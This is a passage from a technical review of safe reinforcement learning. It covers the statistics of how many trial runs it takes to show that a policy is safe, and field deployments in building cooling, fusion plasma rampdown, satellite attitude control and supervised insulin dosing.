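Like many safety filters, SABRE makes each trial safer but doesn't reduce the number of trials. It relies on an ordinary learning algorithm to reach the disputed states and later the reward. For a table of 100 states, Bennett and colleagues' full bound is about 2 × 10^17 episodes with ε = 0.5, even without the complexity measures for the safety rules. The relaxed bound of Vaswani and colleagues for the same plant was 2 million single-step queries.

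In a small simulated test with five steps per episode and four actions, SABRE took no unsafe actions in 7,000 episodes and ended close to the best possible reward. It queried labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, or roughly 70 if each step counts as one pair. A standard algorithm without safety measures reached a similar reward but took many unsafe actions.

The guarantee fails if the family of rules leaves out the true one. Suppose the family contains only rules with a single speed limit, and the engineer correctly labels 50% and 80% as safe for the vibrating compressor. Every remaining rule then classes 65% as safe, so SABRE may run the machine at that speed without asking. The labels must also be correct, because the policy may repeat a wrongly approved action thousands of times. An action is harder to judge when its harm comes much later, as when a chiller slowly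 fouls.

Labelling individual actions is tedious for people. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, instead have the evaluator label a whole run or a segment of it, as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. They request labels only for runs with enough unfamiliar states, so the requests become rarer as training goes on. Their method then gives each state the label of its segment and learns which states appear mostly in unsafe segments. With enough feedback on every state, its mistakes are cautious, because it may classify a safe state as unsafe if that state often appears in the same segments as an unsafe one. But the evaluator sees a run only after it has happened, so the labels can't protect the system during that run. The method is therefore better suited to a simulator, where the learner can have accidents before it is used on the real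 system.

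## How many trial runs it takes to show that a policy is safe

A policy learned from few queries may still need many test runs before anyone should rely on it. Vignola and colleagues' race car improved on its starting policy within 75 episodes. Showing with 95% confidence that the improved policy fails in fewer than one run in 1,000 would take about 3,000 more runs, even if none of them failed.

The calculation requires only a definition of failure and a series of independent runs under normal operating conditions, regardless of how the policy learned or how it works internally.

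### Counting clean runs

Suppose the owner of the cooling plant will accept a policy only if it fails in less than a share p of its runs. A policy that fails exactly that often gets through one run with probability 1−p, and through n independent runs with probability (1−p)^n. This is the chance that an unacceptable policy passes by luck. The owner picks the largest chance they can tolerate, δ, and requires (1−p)^n ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives

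n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−p)

| Failure limit p | Confidence 1−δ | Clean runs needed | Time at one run a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 45 | 45 days |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 | 8 years |
| 1 in a million | 95% | About 3 million | 8,200 years |

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy's failure rate is below a small limit p takes about 3/p runs without a failure, so a limit ten times as strict takes ten times as many runs. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more runs.

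The same formula gives the highest failure rate consistent with a series of trials without failures. Each SPiDR policy had ten trials on the Go1 robot. Ten trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 26% at 95% confidence. Yun and colleagues' drone completed 10,000 safe episodes, which rules out rates above 0.03%, but only for the simulated drone.

A confidence of 90% means that a policy with a failure rate at the limit would pass the test at most 10% of the time, not that a policy that passes has a 90% chance of being safe. Good policies can also fail the test, because a policy with a failure rate of 1% has a 36% chance of at least one failure in 45 runs. The runs also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange at a plant, because 45 days in a mild spring all test much the same conditions.

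### When some runs fail

A single failure doesn't have to end the test. The *Clopper-Pearson bound* handles k failures in n runs by finding the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly δ:

Σ C(n,i) p^i (1−p)^(n−i) = δ, summed from i = 0 to k

C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. When k = 0, this reduces to the formula for runs without failures. The bound is exact for any number of runs, whereas the usual bell-curve approximation is unreliable when failures are rare.

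GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, calculated how many runs it takes to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence:

| Failures seen | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The closer a policy's failure rate is to the allowed limit, the more runs it takes to tell them apart, and halving the gap takes about four times as many. If a policy fails in 4% of its runs, showing that its failure rate is below 5% takes about 870 runs. If it fails in 4.9%, this takes nearly 80,000, so it is often quicker to improve a borderline policy than to prove that it is good enough.

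GS and colleagues suggest adding runs gradually while success still looks possible. This saves runs, but an owner who checks the table after each batch gives a bad policy several chances to pass. Suppose the owner accepts after 45 clean runs and otherwise continues to 77, accepting if there was only one failure. A policy that fails 5% of the time then passes 14.5% of the time instead of 10%. If the owner adds a third check at 105 runs and accepts two failures there, it passes about 18% of the time. To keep the pass rate at 10%, the owner has to fix the checkpoints in advance and use a stricter bound at each.

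### Twelve policies in a simulator

CORE-RL, published in October 2026, is a test procedure for buyers who can only feed states to a vendor's policy and observe its actions. A run counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds the safety budget, because counting only safety violations would favor a policy that ends every run immediately. In a simulated car task, one policy exceeded the budget in only 3.7% of runs but missed its goal in 10.1%, for a combined failure rate of 13.7%.

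GS and colleagues trained 12 policies, using four algorithms on each of three simulated tasks, and ran each policy 10,000 times per setting. Only two met the 5% limit on failures under normal conditions. Another car policy failed in 4.6% of its runs, but they rejected it because the upper confidence bound on its failure rate was 5.1%. The bound was above the limit because they had split the permitted 10% risk of error across the nine noise settings they planned to test. Without that correction, it would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

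Further trials added noise to the sensors and actions, changed the car's mass and friction, and delayed its actions. The settings in which a policy still meets the limit make up its *operational design domain*, and a buyer may use the policy only in those settings. One policy steered a simulated robot to a goal with a 2.9% failure rate. Noise in its actions made almost no difference, but 5% noise in its sensor readings raised the failure rate to 39%.

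The results also depend heavily on the safety budget. The researchers trained the safety-aware policies for a budget of 25 but tested them against one of 100. For the best policy on a simulated walking task, tightening the test budget to 25 raised the average upper bound in one group of noise tests from 3% to 80%.

Every run took place in a simulator, and GS and colleagues leave tests on a deployed system to future work. The certificate therefore covers the policy's behaviour in the simulator, and the owner still has to allow for differences between the simulator and the real system.

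### New plants and new patients

A vendor may want to sell one policy to many plants, including ones where nobody has tested it. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee for this case. It has to allow for two kinds of luck: which plants the vendor happened to test, and how the runs at each of them turned out. The calculation goes as follows:

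1. At each sampled plant, run the policy many times and use the Clopper-Pearson method to find a lower bound on its success rate.
2. Count the plants whose bound falls short of the required rate.
3. Allow for the chance that a few of the bounds are wrong.
4. Calculate the smallest share of all plants that could meet the requirement, given these results.

Suppose the policy completes 1,000 clean runs at each of 250 plants. With the confidence levels that Schnitzer and colleagues use (99.99% for each plant and 99% overall), its success rate at each tested plant is at least 99.1%. The theorem guarantees that the policy would reach that rate at no fewer than 94% of new plants. If the vendor knew the 250 success rates exactly, the guaranteed share would be about 98%.

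In simulated tests, the guaranteed shares stayed below those measured in 10 million runs per environment, as they should. But the guarantee only applies if the new plant comes from the same population as the sample, so testing 250 plants in Finland doesn't support a guarantee for a plant in Singapore.

A patient starting treatment needs a different guarantee, one that covers a single future episode. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that standard bounds can then use only one run per sampled task, because runs on the same task share that task's particular conditions. The 250,000 runs in the example would count as 250, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1.2% at 95% confidence. In a hospital, each patient is a new task, so showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 patients with no failures.

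### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before it arose in reinforcement learning. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy on a test bench, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

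Developers usually fix each bug they find, so the two NASA researchers asked whether the trend of improvement could make up for the missing test time. They fitted a trend to one experimental program and extended it to the required reliability. The developers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and the last bug would have taken about 340,000 years to show up.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that a computer can test quickly. A controller that decides every five minutes, like Luo and colleagues', makes only 120 decisions in ten hours. If simulating each decision takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a testing time of 380 years on one computer, or less than five months on a thousand.

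Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, expressed the limit as a forecast. For an observer with no prior knowledge of a system, the chance that it runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. To have a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure. Repairing a fault may introduce a new one, and only another long period without failure can show that it didn't.

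Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation now makes very long tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment can be trusted, particularly the program that marks each result as right or wrong. They also explain that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for, and they reject the common reading that their argument set a fixed limit.

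### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) applies the formula for clean runs to driverless cars, counting each mile as a run. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse takes 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

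That figure assumes that the car causes no deaths during testing. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average over that distance, and a car twice as safe would still have a 78% chance of causing at least one. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, testers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles and record about 96 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so by the same formula, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car matches human drivers on injuries.

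The robotaxi company Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance RAND calculated. In September 2026, it published safety figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June (271.3 million, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

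For injuries, this is strong evidence. The article reports the second reduction as 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 58 expected and three observed. The true average could plausibly be as high as 7.8 if the count of three was lucky, but that would still be 87% below the 58 expected of human drivers. The IIHS, an insurers' institute, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

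The mileage is too low for a firm conclusion about deaths. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence. Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

The comparison also depends on the human benchmark. According to Clubic, Waymo applies a 32% correction to the human injury-crash figures because drivers don't report every minor crash. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who object that new cars with expensive sensors are being compared with an average fleet that includes old cars. If so, the result may mostly reflect the benefit of automatic emergency braking. That matters for judging the software, but less for pedestrians, who benefit either way.

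The results also do not automatically carry over to other conditions, because they cover city streets in five metropolitan areas. Waymo has developed the system through several generations, whereas the formula assumes that the policy does not change.

Kalra and Paddock argued that nobody could drive this far before putting the cars on sale. Waymo's record fits that argument. The company gathered most of its evidence by carrying passengers, so the public bore part of the risk of the test.

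### Making dangerous situations more common

Most test runs are uneventful, so a tester can avoid many of them by making dangerous situations more frequent. *Importance sampling* does this, then weights the results to correct for the changed frequency. Off-policy evaluation weights old records in a similar way, but here the tester changes how often situations occur and keeps the policy the same.

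Suppose a temperature sensor at the cooling plant fails on one day in 10,000, and the policy then overheats the building 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is one in a million, so the tester would need about 50 million ordinary runs to see 50 failures, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%.

In a simulator, the tester can make the sensor fail in half of all runs. The tester then weights each of those runs by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, because a broken sensor is that much less likely in reality. Out of 10,000 runs, about 5,000 have a broken sensor, and 50 of those end in failure. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one in a million, from a 5,000th of the runs that ordinary testing would need. Staff could also do this on the real plant by feeding the controller false readings, with someone ready to take over.

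Importance sampling measures known dangers efficiently, but it can't show that the list of dangers is complete. The other 5,000 runs cover days with a working sensor. If none of them fails, they rule out only failure rates above 0.06% on those days, which is 600 times the estimate. A problem nobody thought of, such as a stuck valve, could be far more dangerous than a faulty sensor and still not show up in these runs.

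Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, then weighted the results by how often real drivers behave that way. A real car drove on test tracks among these virtual vehicles, and the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving. At those rates, RAND's 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000. The weights come from records of human driving, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of those records.

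An *adversarial search* looks for conditions in which the policy fails, without weighting the results. It can reveal a fault quickly, and one serious failure may be enough to reject a policy. But because the tester chooses difficult conditions, the share of runs that fail doesn't show how often the policy would fail in normal use.

A search may also find no failures because the search itself is weak. CORE-RL includes an attack that shifts sensor readings by up to a set amount. On the robot task, an attack of size 0.06 left the failure rate at 2.9%, while random noise of size 0.05 raised it to between 25% and 39%, depending on the type of noise. An effective attack should cause at least as many failures as random noise of similar size, so either the attack was weak or the two sizes are on different scales.

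### Adding evidence from outside the test

An owner rarely starts with no knowledge at all. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 calculation can include earlier evidence, and in its simplest form the evidence counts as b extra hours of clean running:

chance of another t hours without failure = (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

If the evidence from simulations and similar plants counts as much as 9,000 hours of operation without failure, a failure-free test of 1,000 hours brings the total to 10,000. That gives an even chance of another 10,000 failure-free hours, ten times as many as the test would support by itself. Almost all of the confidence then comes from the owner's judgement of the earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that someone who needs a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must be almost convinced before the test that the system will achieve the million.

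A company's good track record is only limited evidence that its next product will be reliable enough. If its first ten products all met their reliability target, and nothing else is known, Laplace's rule of succession gives an 11/12 chance (about 92%) that the next one will. That is far too low for a system that has to be nearly certain to work.

Testing the parts separately can save many more runs. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous error on one day in 1,000, and a safety filter misses one such error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the plant overheats on one day in a million. The owner can then check each part with about 3,000 failure-free runs, instead of checking the whole system with 3 million.

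Both 1993 papers warn against assuming that failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. A heat wave could likewise cause both the policy and the filter to fail. If the policy fails only on such days, and the filter then misses one error in ten, the combined failure rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate that assumes independence.

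The owner can avoid the assumption by testing the filter in the situations where the policy fails. If the policy completes 2,995 ordinary runs without an error, and the filter then handles 29 realistic staged errors, the combined failure rate is below one in 10,000 with at least 90% confidence. Showing the same by testing the policy and filter together in ordinary operation would take about 23,000 runs without a failure. The staged errors must be the kinds the policy would really make, which are difficult to stage when no errors have been observed.

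## What happened with working plants, patients and spacecraft

Published trials on working systems have used far fewer queries than the theory requires. One team let its controller explore a data centre for three hours, another ran nine plasma experiments, and a third treated 16 patients. The teams used existing records, learned models and simulators in place of the remaining queries. These substitutes were usually good enough for the task, but several left out something important that the teams discovered only on the real system.

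### Cooling and heating buildings

Overheating can slow or damage the servers in a data centre, so a learner can't try arbitrary settings. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) therefore limited exploration on a large server floor to small random changes to each fan and water valve, made every 30 seconds within a range that past records suggested was safe. After three hours, or 360 time steps, the learner had enough data to fit a model of how the fans and valves affect temperature and air pressure. It then used this model for model predictive control, replanning at every step.

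The researchers needed so little data because they made strong assumptions, including that the system is linear and that each sensor depends only on nearby equipment. The floor also has dozens of similar cooling units in a regular layout, so the units share parameters in the model and each time step provides many examples of the same relationship. Setting up the cooling of a new server floor normally takes weeks.

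The researchers compared this model with two others, running the floor with each for about a day. One was trained on a week of the old controllers' logs, 56 times as much data. The other was trained on three hours in which the learner always took the action it predicted to be best, without exploring. The researchers grouped the results by server load and water temperature. Running the floor cost 3% to 12% more with the model trained on logs than with the model trained on exploration data, and 18% to 31% more with the model trained without exploration. The old controllers had kept conditions so steady that their logs contained little information about other settings.

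Power and water also cost 6% less under the new controller than under the old ones when it pursued the same kind of temperature target, and about 9% less when it controlled the air temperature at the servers directly. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports a cost reduction of 17.9%, but this figure matches the fall in the score the controller was optimizing, which only approximates the money spent. The old controllers were cheaper when the load was light and the water was cold, and tests of a day or a week can't show how the system would perform over a year.

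Luo and colleagues had the same trouble with logs at their two chiller plants. The old controller followed fixed rules, so many of its actions never varied, and neural networks trained on its logs ignored the actions and predicted from the state alone. The team eventually discarded these logs and trained only on data from its own controller, which explored in 5% of its decisions, even though the logs held about ten times as much data.

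Exploring on a working plant required extensive safeguards. The new controller had to obey 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. The old controller took over automatically if the new one broke a constraint by too much or couldn't find a permitted action. The team and the company that managed the building system could also switch the new controller off, and only a person could switch it back on.

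Much of the work went into defining the constraints. Facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some rules contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action. Others prohibited settings that the old controller used routinely, so the engineers relaxed those rules.

Each test lasted three months, and the two controllers ran the plant on alternate days, so the learned controller ran each plant for about 45 days and made roughly 13,000 decisions there. It used 9% less energy than the old controller at one site and 13% less at the other. In one of the tests, it broke the sensor limits about as often as the old controller. The team couldn't determine which of its many fixes had helped, because each comparison would have needed its own long trial.

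In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a learned controller in an occupied house in Indiana for a month without first training it in a simulator. Their original method proved unworkable, so they modified it substantially. The modified version used 20.9% less heating energy than a constant thermostat setting, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6% to 38.3%. It also kept the house cooler, particularly while it was still adapting, which may explain some of the saving. The occupants reported discomfort three times.

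The same researchers also ran a conventional model predictive controller in the house for a month. It saved 18.1% with acceptable comfort and needed about as much data as reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning was that it took less engineering work, an estimated six days for a new house instead of nine.

Other building projects relied entirely on substitutes for querying the real system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes a controller that moved from a digital twin to a real home without further training. The twin didn't accurately reproduce how the sun warms the building, which was one of the main differences between the two. Offline learning, which uses only existing records, can also succeed. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Zhan and colleagues reported that it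 saved 14% to 21% of energy in a working data centre. Whether records are enough seems to depend on how much the old controller varied its actions.

### Shutting down a plasma

A *tokamak* is an experimental fusion reactor that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma (a hot, electrically charged gas) in a ring-shaped chamber. Time on the machine is scarce, and a run, called a shot, can end in a *disruption*, a sudden loss of the plasma that can damage the machine. Operators can reduce this risk by lowering the plasma's current and energy in a controlled *rampdown*, but the rampdown itself often pushes the plasma towards instability.

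*Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments at the JET tokamak in which raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes was enough to increase the disruption rate from about 20% to about 50%. Wang and Pau's team worked at TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, where an earlier team had used reinforcement learning in 2022 to control the magnetic coils during a shot. Wang and Pau's team instead used it to plan each rampdown in advance. Engineers then programmed the plan into the machine by hand, so they could inspect every action before the shot.

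The plans came from a learned model that combined simple physics with neural networks. The team trained it on 311 past rampdowns, only five of which came from the high-performance conditions they wanted to test. Earlier neural networks without built-in physics had often needed thousands of shots. The model could simulate about 10,000 rampdowns a second, and the planning algorithm looked for one that would stay within several stability limits under many random variations.

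The experiment used nine real shots:

1. The first reached its target current and energy before disrupting, but the machine followed the planned plasma shape poorly because of an old software fault.
2. The team spent the next two shots fixing the fault.
3. The fourth disrupted. The plasma had become unstable because of a small error in the gap between it and the inner wall, which the plan hadn't allowed for.
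4. The last five all ended at low current and energy.

After the fourth shot, the team added random gap errors to the simulated training. Later shots had similar errors but no similar rise in instability. One real shot had revealed a problem that more simulated training would not have, as with the stuck valve in the earlier example.

In the final two shots, the team tested the model outside its data by raising the current from 140,000 to 170,000 amperes in high-performance conditions for which TCV had no rampdown records. The team predicted the plasma's behaviour beforehand, and both shots succeeded.

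With so few shots, the statistics depend on which ones are included. The plasma's energy at the end was significantly lower than in five earlier high-performance shots. Its current was significantly lower if the two debugging shots were left out (p = 0.024), but not if they were included (p = 0.12). The team advises caution, partly because the condition of a tokamak's walls changes over time and affects the results.

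*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists several other tokamaks on which researchers have reported controlling plasma with reinforcement learning. The paper's own controller, which handles the phase in which the plasma current rises, has run only in simulation. In 1,024 simulated shots with different targets, it brought the plasma into the intended type of configuration in 86% of cases and kept it there to the end in 58%. At the highest currents, it kept the plasma there to the end in 28% of cases, although Adishchev and colleagues think some of those targets may be physically impossible. Finding these limits by trial and error on a real tokamak would mean hundreds of failed shots.

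### Turning a satellite

If an experiment sends a small satellite into a fast spin, nobody can reset it by hand. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained a controller to turn InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite, to a chosen orientation by speeding up or slowing down three internal wheels. The final round of training used a billion simulated one-second steps, which would have taken about 32 years in orbit, where each experiment could last at most 15 minutes.

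The controller never trained on the satellite, but its simulator relied on real measurements. The team measured sensor noise on ground hardware in a vacuum chamber, then used data from orbit to correct its estimates of the satellite's inertia and magnetism. The team also varied these properties during training, a technique called domain randomization.

The satellite still differed from the simulator. A wheel could take up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on. At low speeds, wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands and then jumped, and their sensors reported changes that hadn't happened. The team left these faults out of the simulator to see whether the controller could handle them without further training.

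Under the learned controller, the satellite settled to within 1° of the target in all 13 manoeuvres, across two sets. It took an average of 75 seconds, compared with 42 seconds in simulations of the same manoeuvres. The satellite's standard controller settled to within 1° in only five of 13 similar manoeuvres. However, that controller's designers had aimed for much looser accuracy and hadn't tuned it after launch, so the comparison doesn't show that learning beats a well-tuned conventional controller. The measurements came from the satellite's own rotation sensors, with no outside reference.

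A separate program called the Safety Cage monitored the wheel speeds and the satellite's rotation. If either exceeded a limit, the program would switch off the learned controller and leave the satellite idle, but it never had to. Idling would have been safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and collects enough power even while tumbling.

NASA tested another learned controller on Astrobee, a robot that flies freely inside the International Space Station. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (2025) reports that the team trained the policy in one simulator, then tested it in a second simulator and on real hardware on the ground before the flight, retraining it if the results were poor. During the flight, the robot moved less than the intended 0.5 metres when it undocked, but *Crossing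 the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025) reports that it stayed within the accepted margin. The team could query real hardware on the ground at lower cost than in space, an option that doesn't exist for patients and most industrial plants.

### Insulin under a doctor's supervision

Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), so the first policy used on patients must already be reasonably good. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) learned a model of how patients respond to insulin from the records of 12,981 hospital patients, covering about 120,000 days of treatment. They trained the policy on this model and also trained it to imitate doctors' doses, which kept it close to accepted practice.

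On records from outside the training set, the patient model's blood sugar predictions were wrong by an average of 2.1 to 2.3 mmol/L, more than a third of the width of the target range (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). A policy free to exploit every prediction of such a model could have been dangerous, so the imitation and the later supervision were important safeguards.

The researchers moved towards real treatment in stages. They first compared the policy's doses for 40 past patients with those of 15 doctors, using a panel of specialists as the reference. The policy's average error was 1.18 units of insulin, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. They then had specialists review its plans for patients at another hospital. Next, doctors at the bedside judged its recommendations for 20 current patients and used the ones they approved.

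They ran a trial only after that, with 16 patients for five days each. Doctors checked the recommendations twice a day and accepted 90% of them. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 mmol/L on the first day to 8.6 on the last, and time in the target range rose from 61% to 86%. Time below the range stayed at about 1%, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

The trial had no comparison group. The patients were in hospital to improve their blood sugar and ate standard meals, so some improvement was likely under any competent treatment. To calculate the sample size, the researchers assumed that blood sugar would fall by 2.5 mmol/L when doctors adjusted treatment as usual, and it fell by exactly that much with the policy. The trial therefore supports using the policy under supervision, but doesn't show that it treats patients better than doctors do.

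In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of automatic insulin control. The simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, models patients whose bodies make little or no insulin. Developers still have to test their systems on people. The acceptance doesn't cover models such as the one for type 2 diabetes, which was built from hospital records.

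### Limits, fallbacks and people

The cases differ mainly in where the training data came from and who or what could stop the policy:

| Case | Real data for training | Trials of the learned policy | Main safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server floor | 3 hours of exploration | About a day per version | Limits on each setting and on the size of changes | 6% to 9% lower cost |
| Two chiller plants | Old logs, then data from the learned controller | About 45 days at each plant | 83 constraints, the old controller and a manual switch | 9% and 13% less energy |
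| Occupied house | Past operating data | One month | The policy changed only the thermostat setting | 20.9% less energy, three reports of discomfort |
| Plasma rampdown | 311 past rampdowns | Nine shots | Stability limits in planning, with every action fixed in advance | Early failures, then five successes |
| Satellite | Sensor tests and flight data to calibrate the simulator | 16 manoeuvres described | Speed limits, automatic shutdown and a 15-minute cap | Accurate but slower than in simulation |
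| Insulin | Records of 12,981 patients | 20 patients at the bedside, then 16 in a trial | Doctors could reject any dose | Lower blood sugar, no comparison group |

None of these teams reports using a sample-complexity guarantee to decide how many real trials to run. Lazic and colleagues considered learning methods with proven performance bounds but rejected one family as highly impractical because it would take far too much computation. They warned that most of the alternatives make unrealistic assumptions about stability and can let the system drift out of control early on. The insulin team did calculate its sample size in advance, but by a standard medical method. The team needed 13 patients for a 90% chance of detecting the expected fall in blood sugar, which is far too few to detect rare harm.

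The teams relied on simple limits and a safe fallback rather than on guarantees. The chiller plants could return to their old controller, the satellite could drift, and a doctor could choose a different dose. A plasma has no comparable resting state, because operators make it safe by ramping it down. The TCV team therefore had to build its safety margin into the plan.

Many of the failures had little to do with learning. Two of the nine plasma shots went to fixing old software, and the satellite's wheels did not respond to commands. The chiller team found sensors stuck on one reading and others that used different units from the constraints. Mulayim and colleagues describe a comparison of controllers in a commercial test building, where failures often came from communication errors between programs. A sample-complexity bound for an idealized system doesn't cover such faults, but a fallback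 controller or a watchful operator can limit the damage from many of them.

### Projects that never reach publication

The published cases probably give too favourable a picture, because a team whose controller fails early has less to write about and a company has little reason to publicize an accident. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a survey by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies on reinforcement learning for buildings had tested it in a real building. The other 89% include projects that never planned a real trial, so they aren't all failures. Mulayim and colleagues found only four earlier peer-reviewed field tests in homes, lasting 43 days in total.

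Abandoned plans sometimes appear in other teams' papers. Djebko and colleagues mention HOPAS, an earlier project that set out to test a learned controller on a European Space Agency satellite. Its full controller ran only in simulation and ground tests.

Selective publication can make a risky method look safe. Suppose 20 hospitals each test an insulin policy on 16 patients, and the policy causes a serious event in 5% of patients. Each trial has a 44% chance of seeing no such event, so about nine of the 20 will see none. If only those nine publish, readers will see results from 144 patients with no serious events. By the formula for clean runs, these results would seem to rule out a rate above 2.1% with 95% confidence, even though the true rate is 5%.

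Even with complete publication, trials of this size couldn't show that harm is rare. Seeing no severe hypoglycaemia in 16 patients rules out only rates above 17%, at 95% confidence. The same limit would apply to the satellite's 16 manoeuvres if they were independent, but most took place one after another in the same two sessions. The chiller plant trials included thousands of decisions, but decisions five minutes apart share the same weather and equipment, and few rare events occur in three months.

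Medicine partly addresses the problem of missing results with public trial registers. The insulin trial was listed on ClinicalTrials.gov, so readers could have found out about it even if the researchers had never published. A similar register for trials on plants, tokamaks and satellites would let readers count the projects that started as well as those that succeeded.
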